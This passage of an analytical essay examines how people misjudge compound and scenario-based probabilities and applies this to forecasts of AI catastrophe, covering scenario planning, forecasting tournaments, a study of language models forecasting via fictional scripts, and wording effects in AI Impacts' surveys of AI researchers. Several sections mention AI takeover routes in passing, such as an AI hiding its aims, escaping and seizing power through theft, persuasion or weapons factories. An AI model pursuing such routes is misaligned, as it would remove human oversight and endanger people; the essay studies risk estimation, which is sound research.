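Even people who list every route to an outcome may underestimate its probability if they combine the routes badly. In Bar-Hillel's marble experiment, reported in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, people overestimated the chance of a run of likely draws and underestimated the chance of at least one unlikely draw. If an AI catastrophe could happen in 20 independent ways, each with a 3% chance, someone whose estimate stays close to 3% will be far below the true total of 46%. Tversky and Kahneman based their warning about relying on scenarios on the same two errors.

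Adding an alternative can even lower people's estimates. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found in two studies that people very often judge "A or B" less likely than one of its parts. The participants had not misread "or" as excluding the case where both happen, and their answers were consistent with averaging the two likelihoods. If one route to disaster has a 10% chance and another has 2%, the average is 6%, although the chance of at least one cannot be below 10%.

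This seems to conflict with support theory, in which extra parts add to the total. The results on atypical diseases suggest that the conflict may be partly explained by the strength of the additions, since strong, familiar ones may raise an estimate while weak ones lower it. A long list of unlikely ways for people to lose influence might therefore leave readers less worried than its two strongest entries alone would.

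Both dramatic and undramatic catastrophes can involve a chain of events or many alternative routes. An AI system could seize power by many routes, including theft, persuasion and control of weapons factories. A slow loss of human influence could depend on a chain in which firms hand over decisions, officials lose the skills to take them back, and voters accept the result. Readers will probably overestimate the probability of whichever catastrophe the writer presents as a chain of likely steps, and underestimate that of one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Bar-Hillel's result is therefore evidence of a bias against undramatic scenarios only if they usually involve more alternatives than dramatic ones.

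### Undescribed or only dull?

The lists in these experiments contain car parts, diagnoses, days and marbles. They don't tell stories, yet naming the items often raised the estimates. People can therefore assign less probability to an outcome because it has no description, whether or not it has a plot. A scenario may also lack one without lacking the other.

| | Has a plot | Has no plot |
|---|---|---|
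| Somebody has described it | An AI system hides its aims, escapes and seizes power | Firms and governments gradually hand over decisions until nobody can take them back |
| Nobody has described it | A takeover by a method that nobody has thought of | A slow harm that nobody has noticed |

The fault-tree experiment concerns the bottom row and suggests that forecasters will neglect a surprising takeover as well as an unnoticed slow harm. Good-story bias concerns the right-hand column. To test for it, researchers need explicitly listed outcomes that differ in how dramatic they are.

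A study of 41 causes of death comes closer to this. Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues told participants, including students and members of the League of Women Voters, that about 50,000 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year. They asked them to estimate how many died from each of the other 40 causes. All the causes were listed, so participants didn't have to think of any themselves.

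| Cause of death | Deaths per year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 99 | 564 |
| Lightning | 107 | 91 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,476 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 7,109 |

People tended to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, which partly explains their low estimates for diabetes and stroke. But it can't explain why they thought homicide killed almost four times as many people as diabetes, when it killed about half as many. Slovic and colleagues describe the overestimated causes as dramatic and sensational, and the underestimated ones as unspectacular, killing one person at a time and common in non-fatal form.

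This is good evidence that people can underrate a danger they have heard of because it is undramatic. It isn't clear that they underrate it because it lacks a plot. A tornado, unlike a murder, has no agent or motive, yet people estimated six times as many deaths from tornadoes as from lightning. Lightning is at least as sudden as a tornado, so the number of victims at once may matter more than suddenness.

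News coverage may also explain the estimates. Barbara Combs and Slovic counted the deaths reported in two American newspapers in alternate months over a year. One paper reported 278 homicide deaths and none from diabetes. People gave higher estimates for causes with more reported deaths. The correlation was about 0.70, and it was stronger when the researchers held the true number of deaths constant. People may have judged fairly from a misleading sample, although Slovic and colleagues note that readers' interests can also influence coverage. If AI forecasters read many accounts of takeovers and few of slow decline, they could become biased in the same way, even if no single account's plot influenced them.

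An undramatic danger is also more likely to go undescribed. Slovic and colleagues say one common reason experts overlook a path to disaster is that they are slow to notice chronic, cumulative effects. People had long recognized mining accidents as a harm of burning coal, but were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems. An expert drawing a fault tree for coal power might have included mining accidents but left out acid rain. The diagram would then hide the slower harm from everyone who used it, including people with no preference for drama.

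Researchers could separate these causes of neglect by giving each AI forecaster one of three versions of a question. The first would include the slow loss of human influence only in a catch-all category, the second would name it in one sentence, and the third would tell it as a story with a central character and a turning point. If the estimated probability of this outcome was higher in the second version than in the first, forecasters had neglected it because nobody had named it. Researchers could attribute a further rise in the third version to the plot only if the second and third versions gave the same information about how the loss would happen.

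## Does working with scenarios make forecasters more or less accurate?

Scenarios change forecasters' judgments, but few researchers have checked whether the new judgments are more accurate. The largest study to do so looked at the short written reasons people gave in a forecasting tournament. Forecasters who named causes or considered several possible futures did no worse than others, which counts against the simple claim that stories make forecasts less accurate. But experts who work through full scenarios can give mutually exclusive futures probabilities that add up to well over 100%, so at least some of those probabilities must be too high.

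### What scenario planning is for

People tend to underestimate the probability of outcomes that nobody has described, and scenario planning is partly a remedy for this. A company or government agency writes several contrasting accounts of the future and asks how its plans would fare in each. The aim is to get people to consider more possibilities, so planners usually don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

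Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, helped found scenario planning in the 1950s with accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that government agencies in the United States and France began using scenarios in the same decade, for policies whose effects would last for decades. The oil company Shell followed in the late 1960s, and its planner Pierre Wack became the method's best-known advocate. Other companies took notice when Shell coped well with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenarios.

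Shell's success is weak evidence of how well scenario planning usually works, since companies whose scenarios missed the oil crisis had no reason to publicise them. A later study linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger firms may simply be more likely to plan this way. There is also no agreed explanation of why it should work. The book chapter *Methods for Building Scenarios* describes how scholars have struggled to interpret the diagram at the end of Wack's second article on the subject. Writers also complain of confusion about what a scenario is, though Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, thinks authors now repeat this complaint as a formula, without its original context.

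### Plausible and probable

Planners use "plausible" to mean that a scenario could happen and that they can explain how, and "probable" to mean that it has a good chance of happening. Plausibility in this sense is close to narrative coherence. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of planning techniques, advises people to prepare for several plausible futures as well as the one they expect. For example, a port authority may need to know that it would go bankrupt if trade fell by half, even if the chance of that is 3%.

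Planners treat a scenario as representing a family of similar futures, and don't expect it to come true exactly as written. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with a 70% chance, the chance that all ten come true is about 3%. The family may be much more probable. Anyone who assigns a probability to a scenario therefore has to decide whether it applies to the exact story or to the family, and which futures the family includes.

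Readers may assign probabilities to scenarios even when planners don't. Some planning guidelines encourage this by recommending scenarios that are about equally likely. A post on scenario planning on the forum LessWrong says, for example, that probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40% would be acceptable, but 1%, 10% and 89% would not. A planner who followed this advice would leave out a catastrophe with a 1% chance. If the planner included it anyway as one of four scenarios, readers might give it roughly a 25% chance, especially since people tend to split probability evenly over whatever is on a list.

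### Confidence after reading scenarios

Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, all with students. Two of these measured confidence. In the first, *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993), business students forecast quantities such as a profit margin or a market share and gave a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which was probably an improvement because people's ranges are usually too narrow. But there was no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just from thinking about the question a second time.

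Schoemaker suggested that scenarios help by using one bias to counteract another. Because of the conjunction fallacy, detailed accounts make extreme outcomes seem more likely, so overconfident people take them more seriously. But the two biases may not be the same size. Reading about an AI catastrophe might improve the estimate of a forecaster who had never considered one, but lead a forecaster who had already allowed for it to overestimate the risk.

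Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 psychology students one scenario, two scenarios or none, and asked them to forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made the students more confident in their forecasts. Students who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one, although planners often use several scenarios to prevent overconfidence.

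The two results may be compatible, although Phadnis and colleagues describe them as contradictory. Schoemaker measured how wide a range people gave, while Kuhn and Sniezek's result is about how confident people said they were. Someone can feel surer of a forecast because they now have reasons for it, and still give a wider range because those reasons revealed new possibilities. Kuhn and Sniezek treated confidence and uncertainty as separate, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected how uncertain the students were.

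Seeing more scenarios doesn't always improve forecasts. In an experiment on production planning, people who received best-case and worst-case scenarios made less accurate forecasts, apparently because they concentrated on whichever scenario fitted the latest sales figure. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock index on the assumption that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Their forecasts changed if they had also seen the opposite scenario. This shouldn't happen, because a best-case scenario has no bearing on what would follow if the worst case came true. Similarly, people might expect worse consequences from an AI takeover if they have also read a scenario in which AI cures diseases.

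### Experts who judged real investments

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on people who make investment decisions for a living, in day-long workshops for three American transport agencies. Executives, government planners and other specialists considered possible investments, such as highways and rail lines, over the next 30 years. The researchers assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, while keeping the mix of employers similar across the groups. The experts said whether the agency should make each investment, and how sure they were, before they saw any scenario, after they discussed their own, and again after they compared them all.

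At an ocean port, 288 of 404 judgments changed after the experts had worked with a single scenario. The direction of change depended on how well the investment suited that scenario.

| How the group rated the investment in its scenario | Judgments that changed | Share that became more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 63% |
| Neither useful nor wasteful | 156 | 48% |
| Wasteful | 70 | 31% |

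The experts tended to move towards investments that suited the future they happened to read about. The result is slightly circular, because the researchers used the same groups' votes to decide which investments were useful. It also doesn't show that the scenario seemed more probable. An expert might favour a new rail line because they now expected the scenario to happen, or because the discussion revealed a use they had overlooked.

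Experts at the port changed 37% of the judgments they had been certain of, compared with 71% of all judgments. If AI forecasters are similar, a scenario will have the most effect on those who haven't yet made up their minds.

Using several scenarios neither reduced nor increased overconfidence on average. The experts' average confidence was 81.1% at the start and 81.4% after they had compared all the scenarios, even though they changed 198 of 285 judgments. At a state transport department, experts were highly certain of 158 of 343 judgments beforehand and 157 afterwards.

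The clearest benefit was that plans became more flexible. At a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50% after the workshops, while the share for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. Flexibility is useful when people can't tell which future will happen, so scenarios could improve decisions without improving forecasts. But these workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion with other specialists might have had the same effect without scenarios. The investments also have a 30-year horizon, so the experiments can't show whose judgments were right.

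### Probabilities that add up to too much

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes how he tested the effect of scenarios on experts' probabilities. He asked specialists about the possible futures of countries such as Canada and had them work through scenarios for how each future could come about. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%, the same subadditivity that the physicians' estimates showed.

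Suppose an expert gives four mutually exclusive futures for a country probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. After imagining how each could happen, the expert raises the last three to 45%, 40% and 25%, which brings the total to 170%. Scaling the numbers back to 100% gives about 35%, 26%, 24% and 15%. The most likely future has dropped from 60% to 35%, although the expert has learned nothing against it. The new forecast is worse if the original numbers were reasonable, but better if the expert had been ignoring the less familiar futures.

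Scenarios had the most effect on the open-minded experts, whom Tetlock called foxes. Foxes draw on many ideas, while the experts he called hedgehogs explain most events with one big theory. Foxes usually forecast better, over both short and long periods. However, CXO Advisory, an investment research site, notes in its summary of the book that even the best foxes lost badly to statistical models. Foxes also responded better to surprising results, changing their beliefs by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs, as Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

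Being willing to change one's mind is useful when responding to events that have happened. Scenarios describe events that only might happen, and Tetlock's open-minded "foxes" may be good at seeing how almost anything could. A careful AI forecaster who reads ten scenarios with an open mind could therefore raise the probability of all ten, whether they are dramatic or dull. Nobody has tried Tetlock's exercise on AI forecasters, but anyone can check for the problem by seeing whether their own probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%.

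### A report for the Israeli foreign minister

Even when experts give probabilities carefully, the people who receive them may take little notice. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes an attempt to give a government such probabilities. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Alon, wanted to know what might follow if peace talks with Egypt succeeded or failed. Zvi Lanir, who worked at the foreign ministry, asked Kahneman to help.

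They described five ways the talks could end, one a success and four failures that differed in who was to blame. They then listed 22 events that might worry a leader, such as an all-out war with Syria or a change of regime in Jordan. Nineteen intelligence analysts, academics and ministry staff estimated the chance of each event by the end of 1975, assuming the talks ended in a particular way. The interviews took three hours on average. To make the probabilities concrete, interviewers asked each expert to choose between betting on the event and betting on the spin of a wheel.

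The experts judged separate events rather than stories, but like every scenario forecaster, they had to assume one step and estimate the chance of another, and they did it badly. Lanir and Kahneman thought their estimates were far too close to 50% to take literally. Analysts with access to secret intelligence gave much the same answers as the others.

Decades later, Lanir and Kahneman noticed what they considered a deeper flaw. The experts had said that failed talks would make war more likely but would not affect the chance of regime change in Jordan or Saudi Arabia. A war would have made those regimes less stable, so by raising the chance of war, failed talks should also have raised the chance of regime change. Lanir and Kahneman concluded that the experts had answered the easier question of whether failed talks would directly cause the event.

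This explanation is reasonable, but the missing effect may have been small. Suppose failure raised the chance of war from 10% to 20%, and a regime had a 25% chance of falling in a war and a 5% chance otherwise. The regime's chance of falling would then rise from 7% to 9%. Some experts may have thought of this indirect route and decided that two percentage points weren't worth mentioning.

If people overlook indirect routes, they could underestimate undramatic scenarios more than dramatic ones. An AI system that attacks a power grid causes a blackout directly. When firms hand routine decisions to machines, the harm may come through several intermediate steps, such as staff losing skills that their successors never learn. A forecaster who considers only direct causes would see little danger in the first step. This argument extrapolates to AI from one small exercise on diplomacy.

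The report's readers showed little interest in the probabilities. When the ministry's director-general learned how much the failure of the talks would raise the chance of war with Syria, he said, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." The minister still found the report unusually helpful, because a few of the experts' judgments and arguments had surprised him and made him think harder. Scenario planners hope for this effect, which doesn't require accurate numbers.

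### What accurate forecasters write

Forecasting tournaments can show whether particular ways of reasoning are associated with accuracy, because their forecasts can be checked against what happened. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, 2026) studied 55,463 forecasts from a tournament on world politics and economics that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Each forecast came with written reasons of at least ten words. An AI model, GPT-4o, scored these reasons for 60 patterns, giving 0 if a pattern was absent, 1 for some evidence and 2 for clear evidence.

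Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. To allow for hard questions, the researchers compared each forecast with the median of the forecasts that other people had just made. They also measured how well each forecaster did over a whole season.

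Three of the patterns are especially relevant to stories:

| Pattern | What the forecaster does |
|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | Names at least one driver of the outcome and uses it clearly in the forecast |
| Scenario reasoning | Explores more than one possible future in a structured way |
| Inside view | Considers only the case at hand, without looking at past events or precedents |

Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the written reasons, and statistical reasoning, such as asking how often similar events had happened before, appeared in 19%. None of the analytical patterns, including causal and scenario reasoning, correlated negatively with accuracy, either for single forecasts or over a season. Forecasters who used causal explanations more were therefore not less accurate, which suggests that such explanations don't generally make forecasts worse.

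The results in the appendix are slightly less favourable to causal reasoning. They come from models that weigh all the patterns at once, so each weight shows what a pattern adds when the others stay the same. The method sets a weight to zero if the pattern adds too little.

| Pattern | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for a forecaster's season |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | −0.003 | −0.010 |
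| Scenario reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| Statistical reasoning | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Inside view | 0 | −0.027 |
| Oversimplifying a complex question | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Forecast matches the stated reasons | 0.023 | 0.046 |

Causal reasoning has a very small negative weight in both models. A forecaster who used one standard deviation more of it than average would have a predicted season score about a hundredth of a standard deviation lower. A second model, which doesn't set small weights to zero, gives scenario reasoning a weight of 0.000 for single forecasts and 0.007 for a season. The researchers had expected scenario reasoning to go with better accuracy, but these results give little support to either advocates or critics of scenarios.

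Inside-view reasoning was associated with lower accuracy over a season. This may be because of what forecasters leave out when they tell a causal story, rather than because of the story itself. A forecaster who explains why a government might fall can also check how often similar governments have fallen. People forecasting AI catastrophe have only looser comparisons, such as earlier technologies, so they may depend more on the inside view than the tournament's forecasters did.

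Karvetski and colleagues also scored how much forecasters wrote about the traits and intentions of the people involved, the pattern closest to a story's agents and motives. They expected it to be associated with lower accuracy, but its weight was zero in both models. This doesn't prove that the pattern is harmless, since another pattern may carry the same information.

The study has important limits as a test of whether stories affect accuracy. Half of the written reasons were no longer than 35 words, enough to name a cause but hardly enough for a plot with a turning point and an ending. People may also write reasons that had little to do with how they made their forecasts. The results are correlations, so a pattern in the reasons might be associated with accuracy only because skilled forecasters happen to use it.

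The tournament's organisers also ran an experiment on training, which Collins describes in *Better forecasting*. Forecasters received less than an hour of training a year, in either scenarios or probability. The scenario training covered drivers of events and best and worst cases, and it taught forecasters that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, the rule Tetlock's experts had broken. Collins considers the training a rare case where teaching people about biases helped. But when Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who had received the probability training with 199 who had received none, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The trained newcomers used more statistics in their written reasons, so training can change how people explain a forecast without reliably making it more accurate.

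Readers were poor judges of which reasons to trust. In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated how useful some of the written reasons were, without seeing the accompanying probabilities. Their average ratings correlated only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast but 0.62 with a measure of length, although forecasts with longer reasons were no more accurate. In a later study with different questions, ratings of helpfulness correlated 0.19 with accuracy, but readers still favoured longer reasons. Someone who reads a long and detailed AI scenario might likewise trust it partly because it is long.

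### Language models asked to write a scene

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, came closer to testing full stories, but on language models rather than people. Lu gave 12 models questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with the same summaries of recent news in both versions of the test. In one version, each model considered what might raise or lower the probability and then gave a number. In the other, it wrote a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which two famous forecasters discussed the question.

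The table shows Brier scores for four of the models on 334 questions from July to September 2024 and on 130 later questions for which Lu collected the news on the day each question opened.

| Model | Main set, direct | Main set, script | Later set, direct | Later set, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
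| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |

Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the script on the main set, and ten did worse on the later set. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the script hurt o3's performance about four times as much on the main set as on the later one. Earlier researchers had found the opposite in one case. GPT-4 was good at naming Grammy winners when they asked it for a story about a family watching the ceremony.

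The two versions also differed in ways unrelated to plot. Lu told the models that the forecasters in the script never got things wrong, because otherwise the characters sometimes discussed their own mistakes. That instruction may have led the models to express less doubt, although the two Claude models became underconfident. The script also asked a model to write as if the outcome were already known, which is a different task from weighing the evidence beforehand. Lu's result is therefore a reason not to ask for forecasts as fiction, but it doesn't show that a coherent scenario would mislead someone who reads it and then makes a forecast. The newest model tested dates from June 2025, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable, so the loss of accuracy may now be smaller or gone.

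## Do AI researchers rate one route to extinction above extinction itself?

In surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers gave a higher average probability to human extinction from people's inability to control AI than to human extinction caused by AI in any way. Different researchers answered the two questions. The average for extinction in any way should have been at least as high, because it includes extinction through loss of control.

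This is the closest thing to a conjunction test on AI experts. The difference in the larger survey is probably not due to chance, but it is small enough that a few dozen people misreading the question could have produced it.

### Three versions of one question

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers several times under its lead researcher, Katja Grace. In 2022 it wrote to people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. In 2023 it also wrote to people who had published in four more conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied in total. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the results for the two years.

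Since 2016 the surveys had included a question about how likely advanced AI was to have "extremely bad" long-run effects, with human extinction as the example. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, explains that this wording seemed ambiguous in retrospect, so she added questions about extinction itself. Each respondent received one version at random:

- The broad question was about future AI advances causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity.
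- The control question was about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome.
- The 100-year question, new in 2023, was the broad question with a time limit of 100 years.

| Question | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 points |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 points |
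| Broad | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

If people go extinct because they can't control an advanced AI system, then AI advances helped cause the extinction by making that system possible. The broad question also covers disasters in which AI stays under control, such as a government using it to design a weapon that kills everyone. The broad question should therefore get at least as high an average as the control question under the conjunction rule, apart from chance variation.

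A time limit also narrows the event, but it doesn't suggest how the event might happen. The mean for the 100-year question was 1.8 points lower than for the broad question, as the rule requires. The control question narrows the event by adding a cause, and its mean was 3.2 points higher than for the broad question.

### Could the difference be chance?

The medians make the difference look larger than it is. The journal version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), reports that 47% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more on the broad question, compared with 51% on the control question. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if only 47% say 10% or more, the median drops to the next popular answer, 5%. A shift of about four people in a hundred was therefore enough to double the median.

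The means are a better guide because they use the size of every answer. The published figures are enough for a rough test, although the calculation here is not one that Grace and colleagues report. The standard error, which shows how much the gap between two groups would typically vary by chance, is

√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 1.2 points.

The 3.2-point gap is about 2.7 times its standard error. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such surveys. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 5.5 points.

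The gap was larger in 2022, at 4.8 points, but far fewer people answered. The gap's standard error is about 2.7 points and its t value about 1.75, so chance would produce a gap this large roughly 8% of the time. Averaging the two years, with more weight on the larger survey, gives a gap of about 3.5 points and a t value of about 3.2. This slightly overstates the evidence if some researchers answered in both years.

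The drop for the 100-year question is less certain. Its t value is only about 1.7, so the time limit may not have lowered the answers. People may have expected any AI catastrophe to happen within a century, in which case the limit would exclude very little.

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, all the averages could be too high. That would not explain the gap, because random assignment spread the worried researchers across the three versions. People who quit partway through could have upset this balance, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey.

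In 2022, Grace of AI Impacts called the higher figure for loss of control "weirdly more" than the figure for AI in general. She suggested that the gap might only reflect that different people answered the two questions and that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, she and her colleagues wrote that the more specific event was "necessarily less probable". They gave noise and the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a typical case, as possible explanations.

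The gap reappeared in 2023, when the control question got four times as many answers and the broad one almost nine times as many. That makes noise, a reasonable explanation in 2022, less convincing. Grace and colleagues then described the answers to the three questions as "mostly consistent", which is fair as a description of the gap's size, only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

Grace also applies the conjunction rule to the results, arguing in the FAQ that if some researchers put a narrower risk at 5% or more, researchers as a whole must put the broader risk at 5% or more. By the same argument, the median of 10% for loss of control implies a median of at least 10% for AI in general, but researchers who answered the broad question gave a median of 5%. Her conclusion that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% risk still holds, but we can't use the argument to determine which of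 the two medians better represents what researchers believe.

### Did some people answer a different question?

The control question is easy to misread. Someone in a hurry might assume that people can't control AI and estimate only how likely extinction would then be. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 50% chance of extinction if they can't. The correct answer to the control question is 20% × 50%, or 10%. If the researcher assumes the loss of control, they will answer 50%, and they might answer 12% to the broad question without breaking any rule of probability.

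A small number of such people could produce the result. The mean for the control question would rise by 3.2 points if 47 of its 661 respondents answered 50% instead of 5%, or if 22 answered 100% instead. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people talk aloud as they took the survey, which should have exposed a common misunderstanding but could easily have missed one that affects 7% of people.

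This explanation also fits the result for the 100-year question. Readers can't mistake a time limit for an assumption, so it wouldn't raise their answers in the same way. The contrast between the two narrower questions therefore doesn't show that people respond to causes as such.

Some researchers may also have misread the broad question by blaming extinction through loss of control on human failure rather than on "AI advances". They would then have left such an extinction out of their answer. This reading is less natural, because it excludes the AI disaster that people discuss most.

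A clearer survey could give one group the statement "people lose control of advanced AI, and this causes human extinction" and another group the statement "AI causes human extinction, through loss of control or in any other way". If the gap disappeared, misreading would be the likely explanation. The existing data could also help, and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum post about the results, links to all the anonymised answers. If a few people took the loss of control as given, the control question should have more very high answers than the broad one, but the answers should otherwise look much alike.

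### A reminder of a cause

The control wording may also have reminded people of a danger they had overlooked. In 2022, AI Impacts told respondents that the survey would take around 15 minutes and asked only for their current best guesses. Someone who reads "future AI advances" in such a survey may think of better chatbots or medical research and not immediately see how these could kill everyone. The control question mentions one way this could happen, which is that humans fail to control AI.

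In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey dealt with extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Of the three questions, the control question comes closest to including a mechanism, and it received the highest estimates. Adding more mechanisms, as van Erven's complaint seems to require, might raise the estimates further.

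Most AI researchers don't specialize in AI risk, so they may need reminding of loss of control even though the idea is famous. In 2023, only about 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. If reminders explain the gap, it should be largest among respondents who had thought least about the subject. The public data would also allow someone to check this.

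The gap fell from 4.8 to 3.2 points between the surveys. ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI had drawn attention to the risks in the meantime, which might have narrowed the gap, but a change of that size could easily be chance.

As with Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters in Istanbul, the gap doesn't show whether answers to the broad question were too low or answers to the control question were too high. But the effect was much smaller among AI researchers. Adding a cause raised their mean estimate by a fifth, while adding an invasion of Poland more than tripled the estimate in Istanbul, although the two studies averaged the answers differently.

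The random errors that Costello and Watts describe might also explain the gap. The lower mean for the 100-year question counts against this, but only slightly, given how uncertain that drop is.

Even if the control wording did raise the estimates, that would be weak evidence of good-story bias. The phrase "human inability to control" gives a cause but no motive, turning point or ending. It fits a slow handover of decisions to machines just as well as a sudden takeover, so respondents probably pictured different things. The results don't show that those who pictured a dramatic catastrophe gave higher estimates.

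### Larger effects of wording

Other differences in wording changed the answers by more than the control wording did, and most of them have no obvious connection with stories.

For the older question about "extremely bad" outcomes, respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% between five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2023 they gave extremely bad outcomes an average of 9%, but the random half of them who received the broad extinction question gave extinction or severe disempowerment 16.2%. Most people would call that outcome extremely bad, so the 9% looks too low or the 16.2% too high.

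A tendency to split probability evenly among the options could explain some of this. An equal share is 20% with five outcomes and 50% when AI either causes extinction or doesn't. But the format was the same in 2022, when the two averages were much closer, at 14% and 15.7%. Some respondents may also have considered a permanent loss of human power bad but not extremely bad, or thought that AI could cause extinction before it could do every task.

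Forecasts of when AI will match people vary even more with the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so a gap of about 70 years makes little sense.

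Before the researchers who considered occupations estimated when all jobs would be automated, they estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons and two other jobs, and tried to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made full automation seem further away. The two versions also differed in their assumptions, because only the researchers who considered tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

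The forecast also depends on the form of the answer. Some researchers gave the number of years until machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and their combined forecast was 17 years. Others gave the probability that machines could do every task by certain dates, and their answers implied 34 years. Neither version includes more of a story than the other.

### From one in twenty to one in millions

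The most extreme effect of wording comes from an experiment on the public, described by Ezra Karger and colleagues in their 2023 report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the experiment alongside the tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated threats to humanity. College graduates were asked about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in different ways, and their typical answers differed by a factor of almost a million. For scale, 5% is a million times larger than 1 in 20 million.

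The people who gave the tiny probabilities had first seen the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and they answered in the form "1 in X". Either the examples or the format could have lowered their answers. The examples may have made people realise how small a probability can be, or led them to think small numbers were expected. In the "1 in X" format, one in ten million is as easy to write as one in ten, while people who answer in percentages may not think of going below 1%.

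A reader commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a forum post about the tournament, proposed an experiment to separate these effects. One group would be shown rare events as percentages, including a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The other would see common events as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. If the examples matter most, the group shown rare events should give lower estimates of extinction even though it answers in percentages.

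An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers. The employee expected the effect to be smaller for the tournament's experts, most of whom had already formed views on the subject. That seems likely, but the experiment didn't include those experts.

Grace gives several reasons to doubt that AI researchers who say 5% really mean something like one in a million. Someone who believed the risk was that small and wanted to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so an answer of 5% is hard to explain. Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, which are hard to interpret as attempts to express tiny risks. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than the rest, even though they had had more time to compare the risk with other unlikely events. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers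 have observed the effect only once, and that the lower answers may not be more reliable.

Her first argument is persuasive for people who have a definite number in mind, but weaker for those who have only a vague sense that the risk is low and look for a number to express it. They might choose 5% from a scale of percentages and one in a million after reading about lightning, without misreporting a belief in either case. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey and told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

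Answer format doesn't explain why the control question got higher answers than the broad one, because respondents answered both as percentages and saw no example odds with either. But if a different format can change some people's answers by a factor of hundreds of thousands, the difference between 16% and 19% is weak evidence about the true level of risk, even if it reliably shows an effect of wording.

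### Newer surveys

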